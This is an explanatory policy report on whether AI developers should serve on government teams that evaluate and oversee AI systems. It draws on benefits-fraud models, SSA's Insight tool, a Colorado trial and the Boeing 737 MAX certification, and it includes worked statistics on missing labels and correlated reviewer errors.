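# AI developers on government oversight and evaluation teams

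## What does it mean to put AI developers on an oversight team?

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to detect fraud, translate text and process benefit applications, among other tasks. A wrong output can cost someone a payment or put them under investigation, so governments have begun to set rules for how agencies test and approve these systems. US federal agencies must have a reviewer examine their most consequential AI before using it, and Canada requires peer review of many automated decision systems. Such review takes technical skill, and the people who have it are often the ones who build the AI. An agency therefore has to decide whether these developers may also work on the teams that check it.

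Suppose a US federal agency that pays a benefit wants to catch fraudulent claims before paying them. Its data scientists propose a machine-learning model that finds patterns in past claims and uses them to score new ones. Claims with high scores would go to an investigator. Before using the model on real claims, the agency has to decide who tests it, who reviews the tests, and who formally accepts the remaining risk.

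This agency is hypothetical, but two European governments have done much the same. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a state benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the tool's public record, no outside company took part, and a DWP employee decides every request that the model flags. According to the research platform openresearch.amsterdam, Amsterdam spent three years developing a model called Slimme Check for welfare applications, piloted it from April to August 2023 and then dropped it.

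### From design to monitoring

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its framework *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) divides the life of an AI system into design, development, deployment and continuous monitoring. These phases often repeat and don't have to follow a strict order.

Design starts in the office that pays the benefit. Its managers state the problem, and data scientists and lawyers help them choose the data and define what the model should predict. The definition takes some thought because a claims database doesn't reliably record which claims are fraudulent. DWP's model learned from the outcomes of earlier advance requests.

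Development means building, training and calibrating the model. A developer is anyone who designs, trains, adapts or codes an AI system, whether employed by the agency or a supplier. *Appendix A*, a list of roles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates design from development but lists data scientists under both.

The next steps depend on how much the system matters. The main federal policy is a memorandum, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, safety, access to government services and similar interests. Agencies must presume that certain listed uses are high-impact, including fraud detection in government services.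 An official who thinks a listed system falls outside the definition must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. A system can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so the benefits agency could not avoid the requirements simply by having investigators.

Before deploying a high-impact system, the agency must run tests that reflect the results it expects in real use. If it cannot see the code, the model or the data, it must test another way, such as by querying the system and observing the outputs. The memorandum does not assign this testing to anyone, but developers will do much of it because they cannot build a working model without checking its predictions as they go. NIST's *Audience* (2023) recommends, as a best practice, that the people who build and use a model stay separate from those who verify and validate it.

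The agency must also complete an AI impact assessment. It covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and the schedule for reassessment. Only the developers can supply some of this information, such as how they prepared the training data. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system then looks for concerns or gaps. The reviewer's comments go into the assessment and to the official who decides whether to accept the risk. The policy calls for delegating this decision to the "lowest appropriate level", so the official who signs for the benefits model may well be a manager in the benefits program rather than the head of the agency.

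The Chief AI Officer sets up the review process, keeps track of high-impact systems and can waive a requirement after giving written reasons. The officer is also responsible for promoting AI, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates". In larger agencies, an AI governance board of senior officials, chaired by the agency's deputy head, coordinates decisions across offices.

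Once the signature is in place, the system passes to its deployer, the person or office that runs it in a program. In the benefits case this is the claims office, which connects the model to its case files and trains the investigators. The agency must monitor the system for as long as it is in use, checking for changes in the system, the data or the conditions of use, and must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply with the required practices. DWP sends its model back to the developers for retraining if performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities. A small, short pilot can go ahead without the full set of practices if the Chief AI Officer certifies it.

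Agencies staff oversight differently. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes an AI safety team at the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the government's procurement and shared digital systems. The team reviews potential high-impact uses, while a board of senior leaders considers requests for waivers. At the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which has far fewer resources, the governance body was still working out its procedure. An "oversight team" may therefore be a few specialists who read assessments or a committee of executives who vote.

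### Evaluation, oversight and audit

The word "oversight" often covers three tasks that call for different people. Evaluation means measuring what a system does. Oversight proper means deciding whether an agency may use the system, and on what conditions. Auditing means having people outside the program check later that the agency did both properly.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a fairness assessment published in July 2025, is an example of evaluation. Analysts measured the share of each group's requests that the model flagged, and the share of those flagged requests that a caseworker then refused. They divided each rate by the same rate for a comparison group, and the department calls a ratio outside the range 0.80 to 1.25 "notable". If the model flagged 6 percent of requests from one group and 4 percent from the comparison group, the ratio would be 1.5. The model flagged non-UK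 nationals more often than UK nationals, but caseworkers refused flagged requests from both groups at equivalent rates. The model also flagged some age groups more often than claimants aged 35 to 44, and a smaller share of those flags proved correct.

The same document records an oversight decision by DWP, which judged it "reasonable and proportionate" to keep the model running and undertook to retrain it. DWP could have decided otherwise on the same figures, as Amsterdam's experience suggests. The evaluation of the Slimme Check pilot found fewer false positives than under the old method, but the city could not determine whether the model discriminated. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* was harsher, describing the system as still "plagued by biases" in the pilot. The responsible alderman stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not exclude unwanted discrimination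 with certainty, and the city council agreed the following April. Both governments had evidence that left the question of fairness open, but they differed on how much risk of unequal treatment to accept, which skill in building models does not settle.

Amsterdam also kept the roles fairly distinct. A development team built the model, and a council of citizens and interest-group representatives advised against it in March 2022. The developers responded by removing variables that might discriminate. Hans de Zwart, a researcher at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, followed the development as an adviser and eventually recommended that the city stop. Elected politicians made the decision.

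The British case is the clearer example of audit. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, covered DWP's model in a report on the department's accounts, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises spending but is not an auditor, concluded that the department "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". The department then promised to publish analysis of bias in its automated systems, according to *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* by the Public Law Project, a legal charity whose evidence the committee used.

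Auditors work under strict rules of independence. GAO asks its own analysts and auditors to attest to their independence biweekly, according to its *Updating Government Auditing Standards*. But auditors still depend on the material evaluators leave behind. *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, says that an outside evaluator's work may focus mainly on an organisation's internal assessments, to the extent that outsiders can see them.

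### The forms that embedding can take

Embedding means making developers or deployers working members of a team that evaluates or oversees AI, rather than consulting them from outside. Officials also use the word for placing AI experts on the teams that build AI systems. GSA's *AI Guide for Government* advises agencies to embed AI professionals in the program offices that carry out the agency's mission, and warns against lending out data scientists from a central pool. An agency that follows this advice may have most of its AI experts on the teams whose systems need checking.

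Self-review is the review of a system by someone who helped build it. GAO's *Independence*, a chapter of the US government auditing standards, defines a "self-review threat" as the danger that auditors will not properly evaluate their own earlier judgments or services. Auditors lose their independence if they design an IT system that plays a significant role in the area under audit, or make more than insignificant changes to its source code. They can answer questions and give routine advice during an audit without losing their independence. These standards apply to auditors, not to reviewers inside a program, but they give some idea of how much help turns a reviewer into a developer.

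Suppose the data scientist who trained an agency's benefits model has a vote on the agency's AI governance board. The data scientist would be reviewing their own work when the board considers that model, but not when it considers a translation tool from another bureau. Federal boards already come close to this arrangement because the Executive Office of the President requires them to include, where relevant, the officials who implement AI in program offices. Those officials are deployers, and one who did not help build a model is not reviewing their own work but is voting on a tool that their office may want to use.

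The data scientist could instead attend as a technical adviser without a vote, to explain how the development team cleaned the data or why it set the threshold where it did. This avoids self-review as long as someone else chooses the tests and writes the findings. If the adviser drafts the findings and the members merely approve them, the lack of a vote makes little difference.

A developer from a different team could also review the benefits model. This avoids self-review, and official guidance supports it. NIST's *Measure* recommends regular assessments by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, by independent assessors, or by both. In the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, experience building such systems is one possible qualification for a reviewer, but involvement in the system under review is a possible conflict of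 interest. Reviewers may talk to the system's developers throughout the review. The guide advises departments to choose reviewers from outside the department, or at least from outside closely related lines of business, and to be wary of arrangements in which two departments review each other's work. The senior official responsible for the program receives the report before launch.

Rotation is harder to classify. A developer might spend a year on the review team and then return to the building team. This is self-review if the developer reviews systems they helped build, which is likely to happen in the first months. GAO counts recent employment in a position of significant influence over the subject of an audit as a self-review threat. It also sees a danger when someone who recently served on the audit team now works for the audited body, because the auditors may be lenient with a former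 colleague.

If the agency bought its model, the developer on the team may be a vendor's engineer who works inside the agency. An engineer who assesses a product they helped to build is engaged in self-review. If only their colleagues built it, the assessment isn't strictly self-review, but the engineer's employer still has money at stake. Some vendor involvement is hard to avoid. According to the University of Ottawa's *Shaping responsible AI in government*, researchers who helped to shape Canada's process found that a vendor would have to take part in the peer review of its own tool, if only to supply information and documents.

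### The question in dispute

Reviewers need knowledge held by the developers they are meant to check. For example, DWP's main performance figure, as given in the DWP record, is that its model is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a random control group. To judge that figure, a reviewer has to know that a flag counts as correct when a caseworker refuses the payment, so a caseworker's mistake can count as the model's success. The reviewer also has to know that caseworkers receive flagged and control-group requests together, without a risk score or any indication that a model sent them, which makes the model less likely to influence their decisions. A reviewer working alone might miss these details, which a developer could explain in a few minutes.

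But a developer's explanation rests on the developer's assumptions. GAO gives the example of a US health-care model for identifying patients who needed extra help. Its developers used spending on care as a stand-in for need. Black patients tended to spend less than white patients with the same needs, so the model gave them lower risk scores and identified too few of them. Researchers found the bias by comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score. The problem was the choice to predict spending, and a reviewer who accepted that choice would have had little reason to look for the bias.

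The benefits agency has to decide whether the model's developer should only answer questions or also choose the tests, write the findings, or vote on the result.

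## What does in-house AI expertise add to risk management, and how good is the evidence?

In-house expertise is the AI skill of an agency's own employees. An agency with this expertise can ask a system's developers how they built it, and their answers can change how the test results should be interpreted. Several studies of government AI support in-house expertise, but most focus on who builds AI systems and discuss only briefly who reviews them.

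### What the file on a system leaves out

Suppose the benefits agency tests its fraud model on past claims, 100 of which are labeled "fraud" because investigators confirmed it. The model flags 90 of the 100, so the test report lists its recall, the share of frauds it finds, as 90 percent.

The model's developer knows that investigators checked only the claims flagged by an older set of rules, and that all other claims were labelled honest by default. If 100 more frauds went unlabelled and the model catches 30 of them, it has found 120 of 200 frauds, so its true recall is 60 percent.

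| | Frauds | Frauds the model flags | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Unlabelled | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All | 200 | 120 | 60% |

The missing labels also distort the count of false alarms, but here they make the model look worse than it is. Suppose the model flags 150 claims. According to the labels, 90 flags are right and 60 are wrong. But 30 of those 60 are frauds that nobody had investigated, so 120 flags are right and 30 are wrong. The model therefore misses two frauds in five and wrongly flags 30 honest people, while a reviewer who had only the test report would think that it finds almost all fraud and wrongly flags 60.

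The developer can warn of this gap, but to measure it the agency would have to investigate a random sample of claims, whatever their scores. This is expensive because fraud is rare, so the sample must be large. If 200 claims in 10,000 are fraudulent, a random sample of 500 will contain about ten frauds. If the model had flagged six of those ten, its estimated recall would be 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 26 to 88 percent. To narrow the interval to ten points either side, the agency would need to investigate about 4,600 claims. DWP already compares its model with a random control group, which could supply this evidence.

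Enforcement agencies face the same difficulty with real models. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, has a model that reads investment advisers' disclosure forms and was trained on cases that staff had referred for enforcement. *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020) lists narrow feedback loops among the risks of the SEC's tools, since past decisions about whom to pursue can shape predictions about whom to pursue next.

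Besides the labels, a developer may know other things about the data that aren't in the file. For example, the developer may have deleted every claim with missing wage records before training the benefits model. If most of those claims came from seasonal workers, the tests give no evidence of how the model treats seasonal workers, even though the agency will use it on them.

The developer also had to choose a threshold, the score above which a claim goes to an investigator. Engstrom and colleagues point out that this choice sets the balance between missed cases and false alarms, so it involves weighing the social cost of each. But the developer may have chosen the threshold for a practical reason, such as the number of cases investigators can handle in a month. A reviewer who knew this would ask what happens to honest claimants if the office hires more investigators and lowers the threshold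 to keep them busy.

The developer also knows about failures they have already fixed. For example, an early version of the model may have flagged dozens of people at a homeless shelter because they shared an address, and the developer may have added an exception for that shelter. The file on the final version might not mention this, but a reviewer who knew about it would want to test the model on student dormitories and care homes, where many people also share an address.

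Developers do not know everything about their own systems. Engstrom and colleagues note that even engineers may not understand how a complex model arrived at a particular result. A developer who received the claims data from another office may never have learned how investigators chose their cases, so the claims staff would be better people to ask. Developers can also have the same blind spots as the colleagues who helped them.

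None of this shows that the developer has to be on the review team. A reviewer can find out in an interview how investigators chose the claims. The argument for membership is that reviewers don't always know what to ask. Someone who has never heard of the shelter has no reason to ask about it, while a developer who hears the test results discussed might remember it. A standard list of questions about labels, deleted data, thresholds and earlier failures would bring out some of the same information without giving the developer any say in the findings.

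### Building AI inside the agency

Engstrom and colleagues make the broadest case for in-house expertise in *Government by Algorithm*, written for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on their procedures. Between January and August 2019, they searched websites, press releases, congressional testimony and other public sources for signs of machine learning at 142 federal agencies. They left out military and intelligence bodies and agencies with fewer than 400 employees. They found 157 use cases at 64 agencies and attributed 84 (53 percent) to in-house developers.

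That share is less reliable than it looks. The researchers included use cases that agencies had only considered. They classed 53 of the 157 as fully deployed, so at least 31 of the 84 in-house projects were still plans or pilots. For 61 percent of all the use cases, they found too little public technical detail to tell exactly what methods the agency used. The count is also about seven years old.

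The report's summary says that expertise inside an agency "yields" AI tools that are better suited to complicated government work and more likely to comply with law and policy. The chapter on staffing says only that building up internal staff "may yield" better-tailored tools. *AI's Promise and Peril for the U.S. Government* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a short policy brief from later that year, returns to the firmer wording.

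Their reasoning is plausible. An agency can safely buy police cars because their quality is easy to measure, but when quality is hard to monitor, a contractor can do poor work without being caught. Much government AI is hard to monitor because its code contains legal and policy choices, which an outside engineer may not know the law well enough to make. Their examples are the Social Security Administration (SSA), where a tool's designers could move back and forth between code and legal questions, and enforcement agencies such as the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the SEC, which must keep revising their tools as offenders find new methods. But the inventory does not rate tools for accuracy or legal compliance, so it cannot show that in-house tools are better than purchased ones.

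### An error checker at Social Security

SSA is the best documented of these examples. Its administrative law judges hear appeals from people whose disability claims it has refused, and an appeals office reviews the judges' decisions. The judges have long differed widely, with some granting benefits in over 90 percent of cases and others in under 10 percent. SSA's Insight software checks decisions for about 30 kinds of possible error, such as a citation to a regulation that does not exist, or a finding about the claimant's abilities that conflicts with the demands of a job. Staff then decide whether each flagged error is real.

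Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, credit the Insight tool to "blended expertise" (knowledge of both the technology and the work). Kurt Glaze, an SSA attorney with an interest in computer science, proposed Insight in 2015. The appeals office could hire only attorneys, so its managers looked for those with a background in a field such as statistics or computer science. These recruits decided cases while they worked out how to use the agency's data. Members of the Appeals Council, which makes the final decision within SSA, had already mapped agency policy onto a decision tree covering about 2,000 types of decision. Legal experts did the slow work of labelling data.

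This mixture of skills helped in practical ways. For instance, Insight needs the claimant's date of birth from SSA's case-processing system to check whether a judge has applied the right age rule. A programmer would have no reason to look for the date without knowing the rule, and a lawyer unfamiliar with the system might not realise that the software could use it.

People inside an agency can also help explain a puzzling result. The appeals office built another model to identify pending appeals that were likely to succeed, so that staff could handle them sooner. It marked 10 percent of cases as likely to succeed, while the average rate of fully favourable decisions was 2.5 to 3 percent. Engstrom and colleagues reported these figures without saying whether the difference was good or bad. According to Glaze and colleagues, SSA officials considered the 10 percent figure an overestimate but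 still found the model useful for moving strong cases up the queue.

It is harder to tell whether Insight reduced errors. *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), an audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, reports the appeals office's study of about 50,000 cases from the first five months in which all its analysts could use the tool. Senior staff sent back 12.6 percent of cases from analysts who had used Insight, compared with 21.5 percent from analysts who had not. Insight users also recorded more errors per decision (0.9 against 0.7) and took 4.7 fewer days per case. But analysts could choose whether to use the tool. If the more careful ones were more likely to use it, some or all of the difference would have existed without Insight.

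Insight later spread to the hearing offices, where staff draft decisions for the judges. SSA had tracked too little information for the auditors to tell whether it improved decisions there. The auditors also surveyed 633 employees with access to the tool, and 302 replied. Of these, 274 had used it, and their answers about how it affected their speed differed by office.

| Effect on processing time | Appeals office (204 users) | Hearing offices (70 users) |
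|---|---|---|
| Faster | 75 (37%) | 7 (10%) |
| No change | 66 (32%) | 32 (46%) |
| Slower | 15 (7%) | 16 (23%) |
| Other answer | 48 (24%) | 15 (21%) |

One user said that Insight gave most of its feedback after a decision was complete, so fixing an error meant rewriting part of the decision. This matters less to appeals analysts, who review decisions that other people have written. Insight's designers came from the appeals office, which may be why the tool suited that office better. If so, their knowledge did not cover the other half of the agency's process.

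The auditors also found two gaps in SSA's own checking. The appeals office had stopped tracking Insight's performance after the first five months because updating the reports by hand took too much staff time. Experts in that office had compiled the policy references behind the flags, and other teams there had checked them, but the SSA office in charge of disability policy had never reviewed whether the flags matched that policy. In the survey, 71 users commented that the flags were inaccurate or needed improvement. The appeals office had plenty of expertise, but it took an outside auditor to point out the missing review, and SSA then agreed to have the policy office do it.

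Another SSA result was later repeated without its caveats. In a pilot that let adjudicators work through similar cases one after another, the agency reported that processing time fell by 12 percent and the number of cases appeals judges returned to staff fell by 7.5 percent. Engstrom and colleagues warned that these benefits might be overstated, since participation was voluntary and it was unclear how SSA had calculated them. Three years later, one of those colleagues, Daniel Ho, told a Senate committee that the pilot had increased speed and accuracy. His written testimony, *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (Ho 2023), attributes the figures to SSA but omits the warning.

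### A trial with a control group

A project with the US Labor Department produced stronger evidence but a less favourable result. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that a Stanford team ran with the department and its counterpart in Colorado. Colorado's adjudicators decide who qualifies for unemployment benefits. When a worker and an employer give different accounts of the job loss, the adjudicator writes follow-up questions to one or both.

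The researchers watched adjudicators at work and noticed that many kept their own collections of questions to copy and edit for each case. The researchers built a tool to do some of this work. One language model suggests topics to follow up, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator picks topics and can add instructions, and another model drafts the questions. Because the claims data had to stay inside Colorado's secure computing environment, the team used open models that it could train and run there.

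The trial used real past cases to compare questions from the AI alone, from adjudicators working with the AI, and from adjudicators without it. Quality-assurance staff judged the questions, and the researchers timed the work.

Compared with unaided adjudicators in the trial, the tool improved neither quality nor efficiency, although it may have reduced differences between adjudicators. An agency without that comparison could well have adopted the tool, because adjudicators rated it highly and the fact-finding it produced was substantially better than that in the historical records. The unaided adjudicators apparently also did better than the historical records, perhaps because people take more care when they know that someone will grade their work. A similar effect could be present in Insight's figures, because analysts in the appeals office's study chose whether to use the tool.

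The people who built the Colorado tool also evaluated it, but they reported that it had not helped. The trial's design made it hard to report otherwise, because they had committed to a control group and other people judged the quality of the questions. An agency that wants developers to take part in testing could copy that design.

The trial also shows that knowing the work does not guarantee a useful tool, since the researchers designed theirs with agency staff and trained it on the state's own claims. But they compared AI help with no AI help, so they did not test whether in-house experts build or review AI better than outsiders do. Colorado was also an unusual partner, which the team chose because it had a secure system that could run the models and leaders willing to give up staff time for the experiment.

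### Outsiders with access to the records

Outside researchers find some problems when they get access to an agency's data. In a comment letter on draft federal AI policy, Stanford RegLab (2023), the research group that worked on the Colorado project, noted that agencies struggle to test for disparities because they often lack demographic data. The IRS, for example, does not ask taxpayers for their race.

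In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Elzayn and colleagues, a team of academic and government researchers, used confidential tax records to compare audit rates by race. They estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their name and where they lived. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, even though it did not use race to select people for audit. Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports workers on low incomes.

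The researchers also simulated other ways of selecting these claimants for audit. Black claimants did not face higher audit rates when the researchers selected the returns with the most underreported tax, but their audit rate tended to rise when the selection focused on wrongly claimed credits. As in GAO's example of the health-care model, the disparity depended heavily on what the system was designed to find.

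The study is good evidence that reviewers need access to an agency's records and to people who understand them. It is weaker evidence for embedding developers in oversight teams, because it did not test whether a team that included the designers of the audit selection system would have found the gap sooner, or at all.

### Reviews that project teams try to avoid

Developers also have to submit their work for review, and they may be less forthcoming if they see the reviewers as opponents. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from six agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal) for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. They were interested in AI agents, which can use software tools and carry out tasks with some independence, but the interviews covered how the agencies already oversaw digital projects in general.

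In these agencies, separate units or individuals handle data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and can veto a project. Project teams approach them when something changes, such as when a new project begins or a prototype moves to its next stage. Once a project is approved, the agencies do not generally treat oversight as a continuing process.

The officials often described relations between project teams and compliance teams as adversarial. A project might go through several slow rounds of changes before the compliance staff approved it. Some officials reported "self-censorship", in which a team cut back its plans before the compliance staff saw them. Officials who had worked in more mixed arrangements reported more successful projects and smoother dealings with compliance. In one such arrangement, a steering team of experts from different functions made compliance work part of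 managing the project.

Cutting back a project before it is reviewed can be beneficial. If a team drops a plan to collect sensitive data because it expects a veto, the prospect of review has prevented a possible harm with little lost. But when a team drops a useful feature to avoid an argument, the public loses that feature and no reviewer ever weighs the choice. Schmitz and colleagues do not report which was more common.

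When the officials praised steering teams, they were describing projects that succeeded and approvals that went smoothly, which does not show that the teams caught more errors. A steering team also brings compliance staff into a project, whereas embedding brings developers into a review. The two may have similar advantages because both get people talking earlier, but a compliance officer who helps to run a project may find it harder to veto. All six officials had taken a course that Schmitz coordinated, and the researchers caution that their findings cannot be applied directly to other countries' administrations.

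### How far the evidence goes

Much of this evidence comes from four studies with overlapping authors, so they should not count as four independent confirmations that in-house expertise works. Ho co-wrote all four: *Government by Algorithm*, the account of Insight, the Colorado trial and the tax-audit study. Glaze created Insight, and his co-author Gerald Ray led many of the appeals office's data projects. Their involvement lets them describe the work in detail, and they acknowledge that formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy have been limited.

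Most of the support also comes from case studies, which are more likely to cover successful projects because an agency has little reason to write about an in-house model that failed in testing. The Colorado trial is an encouraging exception. Despite its disappointing result, the project won an award from the Center for Civic Futures, a nonprofit that works on responsible AI in government. According to Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool*, the Center thought the project stood out for its commitment to evidence and evaluation.

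Ho gave the Senate a good argument for in-house expertise that does not depend on these success stories: "Government cannot govern AI if it does not understand AI". Ho's example was the approval of medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration appears to have approved AI devices after tests at a small number of hospitals, although a system that works well at one hospital can do much worse at another. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argues that legislatures and courts lack the capacity and insight to govern agencies' algorithms from outside.

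Both arguments are about having skilled people in government, and neither requires those people to review systems they built. An official who understands machine learning can ask a manufacturer for results from more hospitals without having worked on the device. A benefits agency could likewise hire a data scientist only to review models, if it can find and afford one. That reviewer would understand recall and probably ask where the labels came from, but would still need the developer to explain the old rules and the homeless shelter.

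None of the studies compares review teams that include a system's developers with those that don't. The only randomised trial among them tested AI help for adjudicators. An agency could run such a comparison fairly cheaply by having someone plant known faults, such as missing fraud labels, in copies of a model's data. Two groups of reviewers would then look for the faults, one with the developer as a member and the other able only to ask the developer questions.

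This test would not show how developers deal with their own mistakes, because the developer would be looking for someone else's and would have no reason to defend them. To learn that, an agency would have to randomly assign new systems to one arrangement or the other and then follow them in use. It could count the faults found after approval, or the decisions that staff and courts later reversed. That would take many systems and probably several years.

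## What is lost when builders review their own systems?

A developer who reviews their own model knows things that its documentation leaves out. But they may repeat the assumptions behind the model, and they and their colleagues may want it to pass. Even if the review is sound, people outside the agency have little reason to trust it.

The best-documented example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017. US regulators let Boeing employees check much of its design. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, and several official investigations then examined how the design had been approved.

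### How Boeing employees came to check a Boeing aircraft

Before a new airliner can carry passengers, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that its design meets safety standards. The FAA delegates part of this work to manufacturers' employees, and Congress has encouraged it to do so (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). The manufacturer pays these employees, but they act for the FAA when they decide whether a design complies. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, known as authorized representatives.

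The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Under an older system, the FAA itself appointed individual engineers, some of them company employees, and each dealt regularly with an FAA contact. By the time of the MAX, Boeing appointed and managed its own representatives, and Boeing managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's experts. The FAA had made this change partly so that its experts would receive fewer inquiries.

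The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 tasks. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, or about one for every 60 Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. Boeing expected pilots to counter any malfunction, although most did not know the software existed.

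In October 2018 a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air flight more than 20 times before it crashed into the Java Sea. The following March, another bad sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

### Assumptions that builders and reviewers share

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. According to the House committee, Boeing did not revise its assumption about pilots. Several authorized representatives knew of the test between 2015 and 2018 and did not tell the FAA, though no specific FAA rule required them to.

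A reviewer who already believes that pilots react quickly can dismiss such a result as the fault of one slow pilot. The representatives may have seen it that way, although fear of their managers would also explain their silence.

The benefits agency's developers could make the same kind of mistake. If they believe investigators have found nearly all past fraud, they will measure recall against the recorded labels and get 90 percent. A teammate who sat in the same meetings will probably run the same test, but an outsider might ask where the labels came from.

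An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model has 100 serious flaws and the builders' tests miss 20 of them. The agency can add one reviewer. A skilled teammate of the builders would also miss 20 percent of the flaws, but tends to miss the same ones they do. An unskilled outsider would miss 60 percent and a skilled outsider 20 percent, regardless of which ones the builders missed.

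When two people's misses are independent, the share of flaws that both miss is one miss rate multiplied by the other. When their misses tend to coincide, the share is higher:

both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates, and *r* is the correlation between the misses. A correlation of 0 means the misses are unrelated. With equal miss rates, a correlation of 1 means both people miss exactly the same flaws. When both rates are 0.2, the square root is 0.16. If the correlation between the teammate's misses and the builders' is 0.5, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12 percent of the flaws.

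| Second reviewer | Share of all flaws missed | Correlation with builders | Flaws left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20 |
| Skilled teammate | 20% | 0.5 | 12 |
| Unskilled outsider | 60% | 0 | 12 |
| Skilled outsider | 20% | 0 | 4 |

The teammate does no better than the unskilled outsider because a second review only helps with the 20 flaws that the builders missed, and the teammate misses 12 of those, or 60 percent. The teammate misses only eight of the 80 flaws that the builders caught, so an agency that tested the teammate on known flaws would see a success rate of 90 percent and might think it had found an excellent reviewer.

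Skill and independence are separate advantages, and in this example losing either one triples the number of flaws that survive. The tie between the teammate and the unskilled outsider depends on the numbers chosen. The teammate would leave eight flaws if the correlation were 0.25 and 16 if it were 0.75. An agency that cannot find a skilled outsider could use both the teammate and the unskilled outsider, which would leave about seven flaws if the outsider's misses were independent of everyone else's.

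### Outsiders who cannot follow the work

The unskilled outsider in this example still finds 40 percent of the flaws, but a real one might approve whatever the developers wrote, and all 20 flaws would remain. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, quotes what Justice John Paul Stevens said while the Supreme Court was deliberating on *Chevron*, a case involving technical questions about emissions: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The justices had at least heard lawyers argue both sides, whereas a reviewer of the benefits model may have only the developer's account.

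An international panel of aviation authorities, cited by the House committee, concluded that the FAA's engineers "may not have had the technical insight" to judge the Boeing 737 MAX's compliance because they had been too little involved. In a staff survey, one FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". The FAA at first reviewed the safety documents for MCAS, the MAX's automated flight-control software, itself but later delegated the review to Boeing. The Department of Transportation's inspector general, whose office audits the FAA, found in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

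The outsiders lacked skill partly because the work had been delegated, and engineers who no longer do the detailed work lose the chance to learn it. The same could happen in an agency that relies on its developers to review their own models. After a few years, it might have nobody else who could review them.

Independent inspections can also fail. In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed lapses at Boeing combined with ineffective FAA inspections and audits, according to MPR News (2025).

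### A stake in the result

Boeing was under heavy pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, and the MAX managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. The program's former general manager told the House committee that the clock was an "excitement generator" and that staff also had to be thorough. After the first flight, Boeing gave the chief project engineer restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule. Neither man was an authorized representative, but the representatives also depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion.

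A 2013 meeting shows how such interests can affect what a regulator learns. Boeing staff discussed how to describe MCAS and noted the risk of "a greater certification and training impact" if they emphasised that it was new. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing Speed Trim system, and an authorized representative agreed. Boeing later told the committee that the team had decided to keep the name MCAS. The committee's staff replied that, according to the same record, Boeing would use that name internally and the Speed Trim description externally.

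The people at that meeting made close scrutiny less likely just by their choice of description, without having to falsify a test. The representative whose job was to protect the FAA's interests went along with it.

Government developers don't usually receive stock options, but they may have promised their managers a launch date. If the benefits developer realises that the fraud labels are incomplete, reporting this could mean months of extra investigations and an awkward conversation with the official who championed the project. The developer may also have spent a year on the model and be reluctant to conclude that it does not work.

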